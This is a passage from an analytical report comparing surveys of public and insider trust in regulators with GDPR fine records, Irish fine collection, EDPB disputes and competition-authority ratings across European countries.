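*Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp, 2022) reports a survey of citizens. Between 21 June and 6 July 2021, the polling company Kantar surveyed 5,765 adults in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway, in samples matched to each population by age, gender and education. The survey included the six-country experiment on enforcement style, so respondents first read an invented case in each field, and about nine in ten also read what the agency had decided to do about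 it. They then rated the agency's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The table gives the averages of the three ratings.

| Average trust in the regulator (1 to 7) | Data protection | Food safety | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5.34 | 5.35 | 5.19 |
| Norway | 5.36 | 5.02 | 5.12 |
| Belgium | 4.86 | 4.88 | 4.67 |
| Denmark | 4.74 | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Germany | 4.81 | 4.67 | 4.41 |
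| Israel | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Average of the six | 4.95 | 4.83 | 4.71 |

Every score is above the midpoint, but few are far above it. In the project's closing paper, *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023) conclude that regulators have largely escaped the general decline of trust in political institutions. They speculate that this is because people see regulators as experts who stand apart from elected politicians.

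The same paper reports that citizens rated data protection regulators slightly higher than finance or food safety regulators, but its table supports this only weakly. Data protection scored higher than finance in all six countries. It was clearly ahead of food safety only in Germany, Israel and Norway, and level or slightly behind in the other three. Its average lead over food safety was 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings differed much more between countries. Averaged over the three fields, Dutch respondents gave 5.29 and Israelis 4.38, a difference of 0.91, which is almost four times the difference between the highest- and lowest-rated fields.

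Even the ranking of the fields by trust may depend on what people had just read. In a separate TiGRE experiment about agencies facing bad press, average scores for the data protection regulator ran from 3.2 to 3.8, all below the midpoint, and food safety did better throughout. The invented cases in the larger survey may also have affected the ranking. Its data protection case was about a hospital, and people may feel more warmly towards a sector that includes hospitals than towards banks. Belgians, for example, trusted the organisations that handle personal data (4.83) almost as much as the authority that supervises them (4.86), while in Danish finance the firms scored 3.53 and the regulator 4.58.

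Most respondents probably knew little about data protection enforcement. When the GDPR was still new, 20% of Europeans knew which public authority was responsible for protecting their data, according to a Eurobarometer poll reported by EUbusiness. Some of TiGRE's respondents must have first heard of the agency they were rating from the questionnaire, much as many Indians first heard of AI from Pew's.

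Aleksovska and colleagues found that respondents trusted a regulator more if they said they knew more about its work, trusted other people in general, or wanted the government to regulate the economy more. The first link fits the idea that citizens respond to what regulators do, provided that what they learn is favourable. The other two fit the view that trust depends mostly on the respondent's own attitudes.

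TiGRE's researchers also ran discussion groups in the six countries, and participants consistently named transparency, expertise and integrity as the main qualities of a trustworthy regulator. Strictness was not among them, but enforcement could still matter to participants as evidence of competence, since people can hardly judge an agency's expertise without some knowledge of its cases.

### What insiders think of enforcement

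People who work with a regulator can see far more of what it does, so TiGRE ran a second survey, of professionals in data protection, finance and food safety. According to the *Methodological report on the TiGRE project expert survey* (Bach, Gaspers and colleagues, 2021), it covered the six countries of the citizen survey plus Poland, Spain and Switzerland, as well as EU officials. From December 2020 onwards, the team invited regulators, ministries, members of parliamentary committees, regulated companies, business and consumer groups, bodies that certify companies, and ombudsmen, but not judges. In regulated companies, they looked for the staff responsible for compliance.

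The survey got usable responses from 1,484 of 8,195 addresses (18%). Some people told the team that the questionnaire was too long or too sensitive, and some organisations let only one employee answer. Those who replied may have had stronger views than those who didn't. The national samples were also small. The Netherlands supplied 90 responses across three fields, and about 30 per field is too few to tell whether Dutch insiders rate their data protection authority's enforcement differently from how, say, Danish insiders rate theirs.

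Insiders rated the content of the rules and the way the country enforced them on scales from 1 ("way too strict") to 7 ("way too loose"). On average, they thought the rules were about right or slightly too strict, and enforcement about right or slightly too loose. They saw enforcement of data protection as a bit too loose and the content of financial rules as a bit too strict. Maggetti and colleagues suggest that data protection is a younger field and still settling down, since the GDPR had applied for less than three years at the time of the survey.

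The finding on data protection is modest. Between 1,218 and 1,223 people answered the questions on strictness. Another question, answered by 1,398 people, asked how confident citizens could be that their data, money or food was safe, and the average answer was fairly confident. The average of "a bit too loose" also doesn't show who wanted more enforcement. Consumer groups and regulated companies both took part, so an average near the middle could reflect broad agreement or two groups with opposing views.

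Citizens gave data protection regulators their highest marks, by a small margin, while insiders thought data protection enforcement was too soft. These views are compatible because the surveys asked about different things. Citizens judged whether an agency was competent, public-spirited and honest, while insiders judged how strict enforcement was across the whole field, including the work of ministries and courts. An authority with able, honest staff but too small a budget to investigate most complaints would deserve a high score from citizens and a "too loose" from insiders.

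The comparison is still some evidence against the simple claim that trust follows enforcement. If citizens trusted stricter regulators more, the field where professionals saw enforcement as soft should have scored lower than the other two, and it didn't. The evidence isn't strong, because the differences are small and the two sets of countries are quite different.

In all three fields, insiders rated regulators lower on benevolence than on ability or integrity. The insider survey defined benevolence as taking into account the interests of "organisations like mine", whereas the citizen survey defined it as taking the public interest into account. A company may therefore rate its regulator low on benevolence simply because the agency puts the public first.

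Insiders had high trust in courts and distrusted them less than any other institution in the survey. Members of parliament were the only group they distrusted more than they trusted. Trust in EU bodies was correlated with trust in national agencies, just as trust in the EU was correlated with trust in one's own country in Pew's data.

### Watchful trust and perceived performance

The finding by Verhoest and colleagues that watchful trust is associated with better regulation comes from the insider survey. The TiGRE team measured watchful trust by asking respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted each institution and, separately, whether their organisation should be watchful in case the institution's actions harmed it. Bach and colleagues used the second question to measure distrust tactfully, because they feared that asking about distrust directly would put people off. They told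 translators that the word for "watchful" should convey "watching one's back".

Asking about trust and watchfulness separately shows combinations that a single scale would hide. Suppose two compliance officers at banks both give the financial regulator 8 out of 10 for trust. If one also gives 8 for watchfulness toward it and the other gives 2, the first shows watchful trust and the second shows what Verhoest and colleagues call good-faith trust. Someone who gives 2 for both probably has little interest in the agency or knowledge of it. Maggetti and colleagues found that many agencies scored high on both trust and watchfulness.

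Verhoest and colleagues then compared these combinations with how insiders rated the whole system of regulation in their field. Insiders rated performance higher where there was watchful trust between the institutions involved. They rated legitimacy, measured by whether they agreed that the processes of enforcement "are as they should be", highest where trust was high and distrust was low, and lower where watchfulness was high. Verhoest and colleagues' explanation is that insiders judge performance by its consequences and legitimacy by whether things are done properly. A system in which everyone checks everyone else may catch more mistakes but leave participants feeling that something is wrong.

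Maggetti and colleagues conclude from this that regulators should not aim for as much trust as possible. They warn that blind trust could let an industry capture the agency that oversees it, and that too much distrust could make people reject the agency's decisions. They also found that relationships among ministries, legislators, interest groups and other bodies mattered even more to performance than trust in the regulator.

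It is doubtful how far this applies to the public. The bank's compliance officer watches in case the regulator hurts the bank, while a citizen who practises watchful trust would check that the regulator isn't too lenient with it. The survey didn't measure how watchful citizens were, so its results don't show whether closer public scrutiny of AI regulators would lead to better regulation.

This research also relies on opinion to measure performance. *Does it matter whom you trust?*, an earlier conference paper by Verhoest, Guaschino and Wynen from the same project, describes performance as protecting citizens from risk while getting companies to comply. The survey recorded only what insiders believed about these enforcement outcomes, for example by asking them to rate from 0 to 10 how far companies in the field complied with the rules. Nobody compared the answers with inspection results, upheld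 fines or the number of people harmed.

Perceived and actual compliance can move in opposite directions. If an agency doubled its inspections and published twice as many violations, companies might comply better for fear of being caught, while insiders, reading about the new cases, might conclude that compliance was getting worse. An agency that stopped inspecting could get a misleadingly good score, since nobody would hear of any violations.

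Another difficulty is that the same people rated both trust and performance. Respondents who generally like the system may give high marks for everything, which creates a link between trust and performance even if neither affects the other. The two ideas are also close. One question asked how confident citizens could be that their data, money or food was safe. Bach and colleagues wrote it to measure trust in regulation, but it could equally measure how well regulation protects people.

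This general goodwill can't explain the whole result, because it should push both ratings the same way, and watchfulness went with higher performance ratings but lower legitimacy ratings. But all the answers came from one round of questions, so they don't show whether institutions perform better because others trust and check them or earn that trust by performing well.

Willems and Verhoest's *Regulatory trust dynamics* proposes a more direct test, using survey data on the same three fields in nine countries. It sets out hypotheses about whether trust in enforcement procedures, in the content of the rules and in the institutions involved each contributes to trust in the whole system, and whether this differs between companies and public bodies. This test would also compare one set of opinions with another.

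## Records against surveys: data protection fines

Data protection authorities have kept official records of their enforcement since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the heads of the national authorities, gathers many of these records in one place. Comparing them with Pew's figures on trust in each country to regulate AI gives a rough test of whether trust matches enforcement, but the result depends heavily on what one counts.

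### Cases, fines, euros and months

Data protection authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion by late 2023, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Germany (2,106 fines) and Spain (1,596) accounted for more than half of the fines. Ireland imposed the most by value, at €2.8 billion, followed by Luxembourg, Italy and France. According to noyb, Slovakia had the highest share of cases ending in a fine, at 6.84%.

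The location of companies' head offices explains most of the gap between the number of fines and their value, so a ranking of countries by value largely reflects where technology companies have settled. When a company handles people's data in several EU countries, one authority takes the lead under the GDPR, usually the one where the company has its main EU establishment. Ireland therefore leads on Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Luxembourg on Amazon. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) shows that a single €746 million fine on Amazon makes up nearly all of Luxembourg's total. In 2025 the Slovak authority imposed 542 fines averaging €865, while the Irish one imposed four averaging €133 million, according to the EDPB (2026).

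Rates have a different weakness: the number of complaints varies between countries for reasons that have little to do with how strict the authority is. In 2022 the Dutch authority received 13,133 complaints and the French one 12,193, although France has almost four times as many people. More complaints mean a lower rate for the same number of fines. People may also complain more readily to an authority they expect to help them. If so, trust would lower the fine rate, and authorities in trusting countries would look lenient even if they were as strict as any other.

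noyb's rate also includes investigations that authorities open on their own initiative. Hungary had opened 3,332 of these by late 2023, more than twice as many as France, and each one without a fine lowers its rate. Nor do authorities all count complaints in the same way. One told the EDPB (2023) that it accepts anonymous reports, and may investigate them, but doesn't count them as complaints.

Journalists, and through them the public, mostly know about the fines that authorities choose to publish. The law firm CMS keeps a public database of fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counted 2,685 by March 2026, far fewer than the authorities had reported more than two years earlier. Spain has led that database for seven years running, while the authorities' own figures put Germany first. CMS attributes part of the difference between countries to their publication practices,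 and DLA Piper adds that some authorities treat fines as confidential.

Counting only fines that survive in court would better reflect the outcome of enforcement. The European Commission found that companies challenged all 26 of Romania's decisions finding a breach and 23% of Dutch ones, and that challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, in 39% of cases. Appeals can also raise fines. In Denmark, where only courts can impose these fines, the authority proposed about €200,700 for ILVA, a furniture company that had kept personal data too long. A district court set the fine at about €13,300, based on ILVA's turnover alone. After consulting the EU's Court of Justice, the High Court used the turnover of the whole corporate group and imposed the amount the authority had proposed. The EDPB's table for 2025 nevertheless lists Denmark's total as €13,300.

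Authorities rank differently again on speed. Complaints took an average of two months to close in Spain, 2.4 in Sweden, 5.2 in Greece, 6 in France, 8.8 in Italy and 13 in Hungary, according to figures that authorities gave the EDPB. Ireland averaged 5.5 months and closed half of its complaints within three. But an authority can close a complaint without deciding whether anyone broke the law. Authorities had settled more than 20,000 complaints amicably by late 2023, and Ireland was among the countries that did so most. Authorities reached a legal determination in only 3.9% of noyb's own cases, the group reported. Large investigations also take longer. The Irish inquiry into TikTok lasted from September 2021 to April 2025.

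### Five countries by hand

noyb named the countries with the highest and lowest fine rates for 2018 to 2023, and five of them are among the nine EU members in Pew's survey. Spearman's rank correlation gives a simple measure of whether the countries with more trust are also those with more fines. It ignores the size of the gaps and compares only the order, running from +1 (the two orders are identical) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (one order is the reverse of the other).

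| | Trust in own country on AI | Trust rank | Fines per 100 cases | Fine rank | Difference in ranks | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 68% | 1 | 0.03 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Sweden | 55% | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Poland | 53% | 3 | 0.18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 47% | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Greece | 22% | 5 | 2.65 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 32. With *n* countries and *d* for each difference in ranks, the coefficient is

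1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 32) / (5 × 24) = −0.6

Among these five countries, trust tends to be lower where fines are more frequent, but chance could easily produce this result. There are 120 ways to order five countries, and 42 of them give a coefficient of at least 0.6 in either direction. If trust and fines were unrelated, a result this strong would occur 35% of the time.

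The negative coefficient comes entirely from the Netherlands and Greece. Trust and the fine rate both fall from Sweden to Poland to France, though the two-point gap between Swedish and Polish trust is within the margin of error. The Dutch rate also depends on how often people complain. If Dutch people had complained only as often per head as French people did in 2022, the same number of fines would have given a rate of roughly 0.12%, just above France's, and the coefficient would have shrunk to −0.3.

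### All nine countries

These five countries are a poor sample because they were included for their extreme rates. noyb's text gives no rates for Germany, Hungary, Italy or Spain, but it places every country it doesn't name between its two extreme groups, so these four must lie between Ireland's 0.26% and Croatia's 2.54%. Among the nine, they rank above Sweden and below Greece, and only the order among the four is unknown.

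That is enough to set limits on the coefficient for all nine countries. It would be −0.07 if the four missing rates followed the order of trust (Germany highest, then Hungary, Spain and Italy) and −0.44 if they followed the reverse order. Both figures include the standard correction for ties, because Spain and Sweden tie on trust. The relationship is therefore negative whatever the missing rates are, and weaker than it looked with five countries.

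Other measures are available for all nine. The table uses EDPB figures for the number of decisions in which authorities used any corrective power in 2022, and the EDPB's annual report for the number and value of fines in 2025. Corrective powers include warnings, reprimands and orders as well as fines. Populations are rounded.

| | Trust in own country on AI | Population (millions) | Corrective decisions, 2022 | Fines, 2025 | Fines, 2025 (€ million) | Euros per head |
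|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 83.6 | 3,261 | 499 | 48.1 | 0.58 |
| Netherlands | 68% | 18.0 | 17 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Hungary | 56% | 9.5 | 170 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Spain | 55% | 49.1 | 774 | 324 | 45.2 | 0.92 |
| Sweden | 55% | 10.6 | 67 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Poland | 53% | 36.5 | 36 | 32 | 15.3 | 0.42 |
| France | 47% | 68.6 | 178 | 84 | 486.9 | 7.10 |
| Italy | 37% | 58.9 | 222 | 190 | 15.0 | 0.25 |
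| Greece | 22% | 10.4 | 51 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.15 |

Ranking the countries on each measure and comparing the order with trust gives these coefficients:

| Enforcement measure | Rank correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Fines per 100 cases, 2018–2023 | between −0.07 and −0.44 |
| Corrective decisions, 2022 | +0.13 |
| Corrective decisions per head, 2022 | +0.36 |
| Number of fines, 2025 | +0.13 |
| Fines per head, 2025 | +0.08 |
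| Euros, 2025 | −0.10 |
| Euros per head, 2025 | −0.16 |

Trust correlates negatively with fine rates and the amount fined in euros, but positively with the number of fines and the number of decisions. With nine countries, a coefficient has to reach about 0.7 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of these comes close. Among the six countries that reported how long complaints take, the correlation between trust and faster closure is close to zero, at −0.06.

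The highest coefficient, +0.36 for corrective decisions per head, depends heavily on Germany, which ranked first on both trust and decisions. The Netherlands doesn't fit even this pattern, since it has the second-highest trust of the nine countries but the fewest decisions, both in total and per head. Hungary and Spain have almost the same level of trust as Sweden but more than twice as many decisions per head.

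A single case can change the euro figures substantially. German authorities imposed €48.1 million in 2025, but €45 million of that came from two fines on one telecommunications company, which had failed to supervise its sales partners and had left customers' eSIM profiles open to outsiders. Without those fines, Germany would drop from second to fifth by value, and the coefficient would go from −0.10 to −0.36. The text of the annual report gives a total of €1,146 million for all authorities, but the rows of its table add up to €1,161 million.

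Among the nine, a country's rank on any of these lists is a poor guide to its rank on trust. These comparisons count against a strong link between trust and enforcement, at least for enforcement measured in these ways, but they cannot rule out a moderate link in either direction.

### What the comparison leaves out

Pew asked about trust to regulate AI, but most of the fines concern matters such as leaked customer records, unwanted marketing and weak passwords. The 2025 cases the EDPB highlighted for Greece, for example, were a fine on a bank after a data breach and fines on Vodafone and one of its contractors. The German example closest to AI was a €492,000 fine from Hamburg's authority on a finance company that used algorithms to reject credit card applications from people with good credit ratings and then failed to explain the rejections. GDPR cases against AI companies were too few to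 affect these totals much.

The records and surveys also cover different periods. Pew finished its European interviews in April 2025, so fines later that year cannot have influenced the answers. The 2025 figures are useful only as an indication of how each authority usually behaves, and for some authorities they are a poor one. France imposed €131 million in fines up to late 2023 and €487 million in 2025 alone. DLA Piper warns that French totals may also include fines under separate rules on electronic privacy. Noyb's rates and the 2022 decisions predate the survey, but their correlations with trust have opposite signs.

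Other differences between countries, most obviously general trust in government, could hide a real link. Testing the earlier predictions requires controlling for that trust, which is hard with only nine countries.

### Why some authorities fine more than others

Some of the variation in fines comes from national law. Denmark doesn't allow its authority to impose administrative fines, the Czech authority cannot fine public bodies, and Slovenia didn't pass the legislation needed for GDPR fines until 2023.

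According to the European Commission, data protection authorities told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that insufficient resources and gaps in expertise were the main limits on their enforcement. Resources affect how many cases an authority can take on, but they explain little of the difference between countries. In 2022 the Spanish authority had 218 staff and used its corrective powers in 774 decisions. The Dutch authority, with about 174 staff, used them in 17 decisions, and the Polish authority, with 259 staff, used them in 36.

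Fines do not consistently follow changes in budget either. Between 2020 and 2024 the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62%, but noyb found no significant increase in its fines. The Greek authority's budget fell by 15%, the only cut among the authorities that gave the EDPB full figures, yet Greece had the highest fine rate of the nine EU members in Pew's survey. Staff numbers are an imperfect measure because many authorities have duties beyond the GDPR. Hungary's, for example, also handles freedom of information.

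noyb treats the Dutch figures for 2023, a budget of almost €37 million against fines of €1.98 million, as a shortfall that stronger enforcement could fill. That comparison assumes that a regulator ought to pay for itself. An authority judged that way would have a reason to go after cases with large fines and neglect the ones where an order or advice would protect people better. The figures are still hard to explain by resources alone, which leaves a large role for enforcement style. Some authorities turn many complaints into formal decisions and others prefer to settle, advise or close them.

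Separating these causes would take a regression across all 30 countries that apply the GDPR, with head offices, complaints, staff and legal powers as predictors. The number of decisions would be a better outcome variable than fines in euros, which Ireland and Luxembourg would dominate.

### Ireland: €4 billion imposed, €20 million collected

The gap between fines imposed and fines collected is widest in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, last updated on 20 April 2026, lists 35 fines totalling €4,038,254,500. That is more than half of the €7.1 billion that DLA Piper counted across Europe since 2018, and it includes eight of the ten largest fines. But the commission had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5% of its total.

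By number, the commission had collected 21 of the 35 fines, or 60%. Most of these were small penalties on banks, universities, councils and health bodies, including one of €1,500. A single payment of €17 million by Meta, the owner of Facebook, over data breaches in 2018 made up about 85% of all the money received. Eleven fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, worth €4.0175 billion, were still under appeal, and Meta's share was about €2.8 billion.

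The pattern was the same in 2025. Foxe reports in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* that the commission imposed more than €530 million in fines that year and had received €125,000 by January 2026. The €125,000 came from a public body that runs schools and training in Dublin. TikTok's €530 million fine remained unpaid.

Irish law accounts for most of this. A fine isn't payable until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the commission must still ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the company has 28 days to pay after the commission sends a payment notice. If the company appeals, the commission can't collect anything until the appeal ends. Technology companies appealed 13 of 15 decisions against them, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

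A company that delays paying a €1.2 billion fine for a year gains €36 million at an interest rate of 3%, which is probably much more than the year's legal fees. Unless a court adds interest or raises the fine, a company can therefore gain from an appeal it expects to lose. A country that required immediate payment of fines and refunded them after successful appeals would collect far more money with the same authority and the same decisions.

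Many of the Irish appeals are also waiting for the EU courts. The commission told Foxe that they depended on a case about WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021 for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. WhatsApp sued the EDPB over the binding decision behind the fine, and the EU's General Court ruled that it had no right to bring the case. WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, the Court of Justice ruled that it could sue. The courts had not yet decided the challenge itself. Meta and TikTok have similar cases pending against other EDPB decisions. The commission said that it did not consider any of its fines uncollectable.

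### When other countries push for higher fines

The EDPB has a role in Irish fines because the lead authority doesn't decide a cross-border case alone. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If it doesn't accept an objection and the authorities can't agree on a compromise, the case goes to the EDPB for a binding decision. The lead authority must then base its final decision on that ruling.

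The European Commission reports that by late 2023 the EDPB had settled nine disputes in this way, each time telling the lead authority to change its draft. At least seven concerned Irish drafts, covering WhatsApp (twice), Facebook (twice), Instagram (twice) and TikTok. The resulting fines came to about €2.57 billion, or 64% of the total the Irish commission has imposed. The EDPB did not necessarily raise the fine each time, since authorities also argue over legal questions such as whether a company needs consent. The Irish Times reports that in the largest case, over Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, the EDPB instructed the Irish commission to impose the €1.2 billion fine.

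noyb, which brought some of these complaints, argues that the EDPB had to force the commission into its toughest decisions. It traces almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines up to 2023 to its own litigation. noyb has an interest in that account, but the commission's own conduct lends it some support. The Irish authority sued the EDPB over parts of three binding decisions, disputing its power to issue them. The General Court dismissed the three cases in January 2025.

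Other evidence is more favourable to the commission. The authority that leads on the largest companies will naturally face more disputes, so seven out of nine doesn't prove that the commission was unusually lenient. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it took as a sign of growing consensus. That year the commission fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China. The commission may have become stricter after losing earlier disputes, or other authorities may have become less inclined to object.

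Authorities in other countries are partly responsible for Ireland's total fines. German authorities raised 101 of the 289 objections that authorities across Europe had reported by late 2023. Crediting each fine to the country that issued it therefore overstates Ireland's independence in enforcement and understates Germany's influence. Irish adults who judged their authority by its fines would be judging decisions it had sometimes resisted.

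### How far Irish adults trust the authority

Pew's survey didn't cover Ireland, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission ran its own. For the commission's *Public Attitudes Survey* (2025), a research company questioned 1,034 adults online between 2 and 9 May 2025. Among those who had heard of the commission, 70% agreed that they trusted it to uphold their right to have their data protected, 67% thought it effective, 67% thought it fair to organisations and 63% thought it fair to individuals.

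The 70% excludes the 32% of adults who had never heard of the commission, so about 48% of all adults both knew of it and trusted it. Only 49% of those who had heard of it agreed that they knew what it does, so at least one in five of them trusted it without claiming to know. Such trust is close to what Mayer and colleagues call confidence. The answers may also be too positive, because the commission paid for the survey and each statement about the commission was favourable, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them.

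High trust despite uncollected fines may mean that people don't know the money hasn't arrived. Or they may know and blame the companies or the courts, which would be reasonable given how Irish law works. They may also care more about the announcement of a fine than its payment. The survey didn't ask about collection, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Fines on technology companies do not seem to be the main reason people trust the commission. When adults were asked which of its eight functions were important, 60% chose making sure that organisations comply with the law and 57% chose issuing fines. Its role as lead EU regulator for large technology companies, which produces more than 99% of the value of its fines, came last at 47%. Among people aged 18 to 24, only 32% thought that role important.

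People who had dealt with the commission had a better opinion of it. About 14% of adults had done so, and for just over half of them the most recent contact was to make a complaint. After the contact, 53% felt more positive about the commission's work and 3% felt more negative. This fits Tyler's view that people care about how an authority treats them, but two-thirds were also satisfied with the outcome, which could explain the improvement just as well. The group was only about 145 respondents.

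The commission's decision against TikTok is dated 30 April 2025, and interviewing for the survey began two days later. News of the fine, one of the largest ever for privacy, may have raised the figures, particularly since television news was the most common way people had heard of the commission (32%), followed by social media (25%). The commission had not surveyed public attitudes before, so there are no earlier figures to check this against.

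The Eurobarometer polls measure awareness, not trust in the authorities. A 2024 poll cited in the *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that 72% of people had heard of the GDPR and 40% knew what it was. The 68% awareness of Ireland's Data Protection Commission isn't comparable with the 20% of Europeans who knew which authority was responsible when the GDPR was new, because recognising a name is easier than recalling one.

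Ireland is nevertheless a good place to study whether fines affect trust. Its Data Protection Commission has imposed the largest fines in Europe, and 55% of adults know that it can issue them. If the commission repeats its survey questions after the courts rule on the WhatsApp and Meta appeals, the answers will show whether trust changes when companies pay the fines or when judges cancel them.

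## Records against surveys: competition cases and food safety

Competition authorities act against companies that fix prices together (cartels), companies that abuse a dominant position, and mergers that would leave too little competition. Many have records going back decades, long enough for any effect of enforcement on trust to appear, but no regular survey asks people in many countries whether they trust their competition authority. In food safety, the EU does ask about trust, but the official records are hard to use as a measure of enforcement.

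### Counting competition cases

The OECD collects case numbers from competition authorities in 66 jurisdictions. New investigations of cartels and of abuse of dominance each fell by about a third between 2015 and 2024. Decisions in the latest three years were about 20% below their peak in cartel cases and 52% below it in abuse cases. Europe had the steepest fall in investigations.

These figures don't prove that authorities have become laxer, because low output can have more than one cause here, as elsewhere. Suppose a country has 100 cartels and its authority catches 15% of them, or 15 cases. If the number of cases later falls to ten, the authority may still be catching 15% of a smaller number of cartels (about 67), or it may be catching only 10% of the original 100. About 57 cartels would escape in the first case and 90 in the second.

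The OECD can't tell which has happened. Budgets have risen, so spending cuts are an unlikely cause, but the OECD offers several explanations. Authorities now make over 20% more merger decisions than in 2015 and may have moved staff to them. Most authorities rely on leniency programmes, under which a cartel member that confesses can escape some or all of its fine, and applications fell by 46% in 2020 alone. Cases need more economic analysis than they used to. The record fines of 2016 to 2018, such as those on Google and on a cartel of truck makers, may also have deterred other companies from breaking the law. In that case the drop in cases would be good news, but no authority measures deterrence continuously.

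Fines vary even more than case numbers. Worldwide fines for abuse of dominance rose more than elevenfold in 2017, then fell by more than half in both 2019 and 2020. In the countries covered by JD Supra's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Report* (2026), total fines reached $7.7 billion in 2025, the highest since 2021, while the number of decisions against companies fell from 341 to 279.

A ranking of countries by fines would depend on a few cases. Italy's competition authority imposed €1.4 billion in fines in 2025, according to MLex's *Italy's AGCM releases 2025 antitrust-enforcement report*. Germany's cartel fines came to €18 million in the year covered by its competition authority's latest annual report (MLex, *Total German cartel fines reached 18 million euros*, 2026). Italy's total is nearly 80 times as large, but about two-thirds of it comes from one cartel of fuel companies, which was fined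 $1.1 billion according to JD Supra's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*. Some of those companies are appealing.

### What competition lawyers think

The OECD publishes totals for regions and for the whole group, but warns in its foreword that these may not reflect each jurisdiction. Competition specialists often compare countries using *Rating Enforcement*, a yearly survey by the trade publication Global Competition Review that gives leading authorities up to five stars. According to the Competition Council of Latvia, the stars take account of factors such as an authority's staff, budget, caseload, speed and fines, and competition lawyers also give their opinions.

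The table lists these star ratings alongside Pew's figures on trust in each country to regulate AI. The ratings are for 2021, as the Austrian competition authority AFCA reported them, except Poland's, which is for 2024.

| | Stars for the competition authority | Trust in own country on AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5 | 70% |
| France | 5 | 47% |
| United States | 5 | 44% |
| Spain | 3.5 | 55% |
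| Greece | 3.5 | 22% |
| Poland | 3 | 53% |

The rank correlation is 0.03, so the two rankings are almost unrelated. Germany and France have the same rating but differ by 23 points on trust, and Spain and Greece differ by 33. Six countries are too few to settle the question, and Pew did not ask about competition authorities. But if a country's reputation for good enforcement in one field carried over to how people see its regulators in general, Greece's trust level should be closer to Spain's.

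Global Competition Review's star ratings reflect both what an authority does and how well its cases hold up. It cut Denmark to two and a half stars after a year in which the authority punished only one cartel, issued no fines for abuse and lost a long-running case against the postal company Post Danmark. It also gave Denmark two and a half stars for its work in 2013, calling Danish enforcement slow and unpredictable. Austria had the smallest staff and budget of any European authority in the 2021 ranking and still got three and a half stars, so money isn't decisive.

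Many of the lawyers consulted for the ratings represent companies before the same authorities, which weakens the ratings. These lawyers know the cases well but may value speed and courtesy more than a consumer would. The Latvian authority's survey of its own reputation has a similar limitation. It found that 89% of law offices considered it safe to entrust the authority with their clients' commercial information. That result measures the authority's standing with professionals and is weak evidence of its standing with the public.

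Academic indices avoid relying on lawyers' opinions, but they mostly describe legislation. Bradford and Chilton (2018), in *Competition Law Around the World from 1889 to 2010*, built an index of how strict each country's competition law is. A country can score high with a strict law that nobody enforces, and the index ends 15 years before Pew's survey.

### Who has heard of the competition authority

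The European Commission has surveyed the public on competition several times. Eurobarometer's *Citizens' perceptions about competition policy* (2019) reports a telephone survey in all 28 countries then in the EU. About 48% of respondents had heard of a competition authority taking a decision against a company. Of those, half thought their national authority had taken it, 35% named the European Commission and 26% didn't know (people could give more than one answer).

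Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of all adults who had heard of a decision and credited their national authority with it.

| | Had heard of a decision | Of those, credited the national authority | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 65% | 46% |
| Czechia | 69% | 64% | 44% |
| Finland | 63% | 69% | 43% |
| Austria | 62% | 32% | 20% |
| EU | 48% | 50% | 24% |

Austrians had heard of decisions almost as often as Germans but were less than half as likely to attribute them to their own authority. Some may have been thinking of German or EU cases. Awareness doesn't seem to require large fines. The Czech authority's highest annual total in a decade was 500 million koruna, a little over $23.5 million, according to MLex's *Czech watchdog issued highest total fines in a decade last year* (2026), yet Czechs were already among the most aware Europeans in 2019.

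Good enforcement doesn't guarantee public recognition. Latvia's competition authority won all seven court cases that ended in 2023, and Global Competition Review gave it five out of five for success in court, the highest score of any country rated. But in 2019 only 34% of Latvians said they would know where to turn with a serious competition problem, the joint lowest figure in the EU. An authority could be fully trustworthy in its ability and still not be trusted by people who don't know it exists.

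A regulator can also become better known because of one of its officials. In Denmark, the share of people who credited the European Commission with the decision they had heard of rose by 23 points between 2014 and 2019, to 54%. The Danish politician Margrethe Vestager became the EU's competition commissioner in November 2014 and fined Google billions of euros in 2017 and 2018. News of a Danish commissioner fining Google is a likely reason for the rise, though the survey had no question about the reason.

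Eurobarometer's *Citizens' Perceptions about Competition Policy*, a questionnaire used in 2022, asks where people would take a problem, which types of case they have read about, whether competition brings better prices, and how important it is to fight cartels. It doesn't measure trust, because it never asks whether people think their authority is competent, fair or honest. When the European Commission published the results, it said they showed strong support for competition policy and its enforcement, according to EuPC's *Eurobarometer surveys show strong support among EU citizens and SMEs* (2022). But a respondent who thinks cartels are a serious problem and the authority is useless could give every answer that counts as support.

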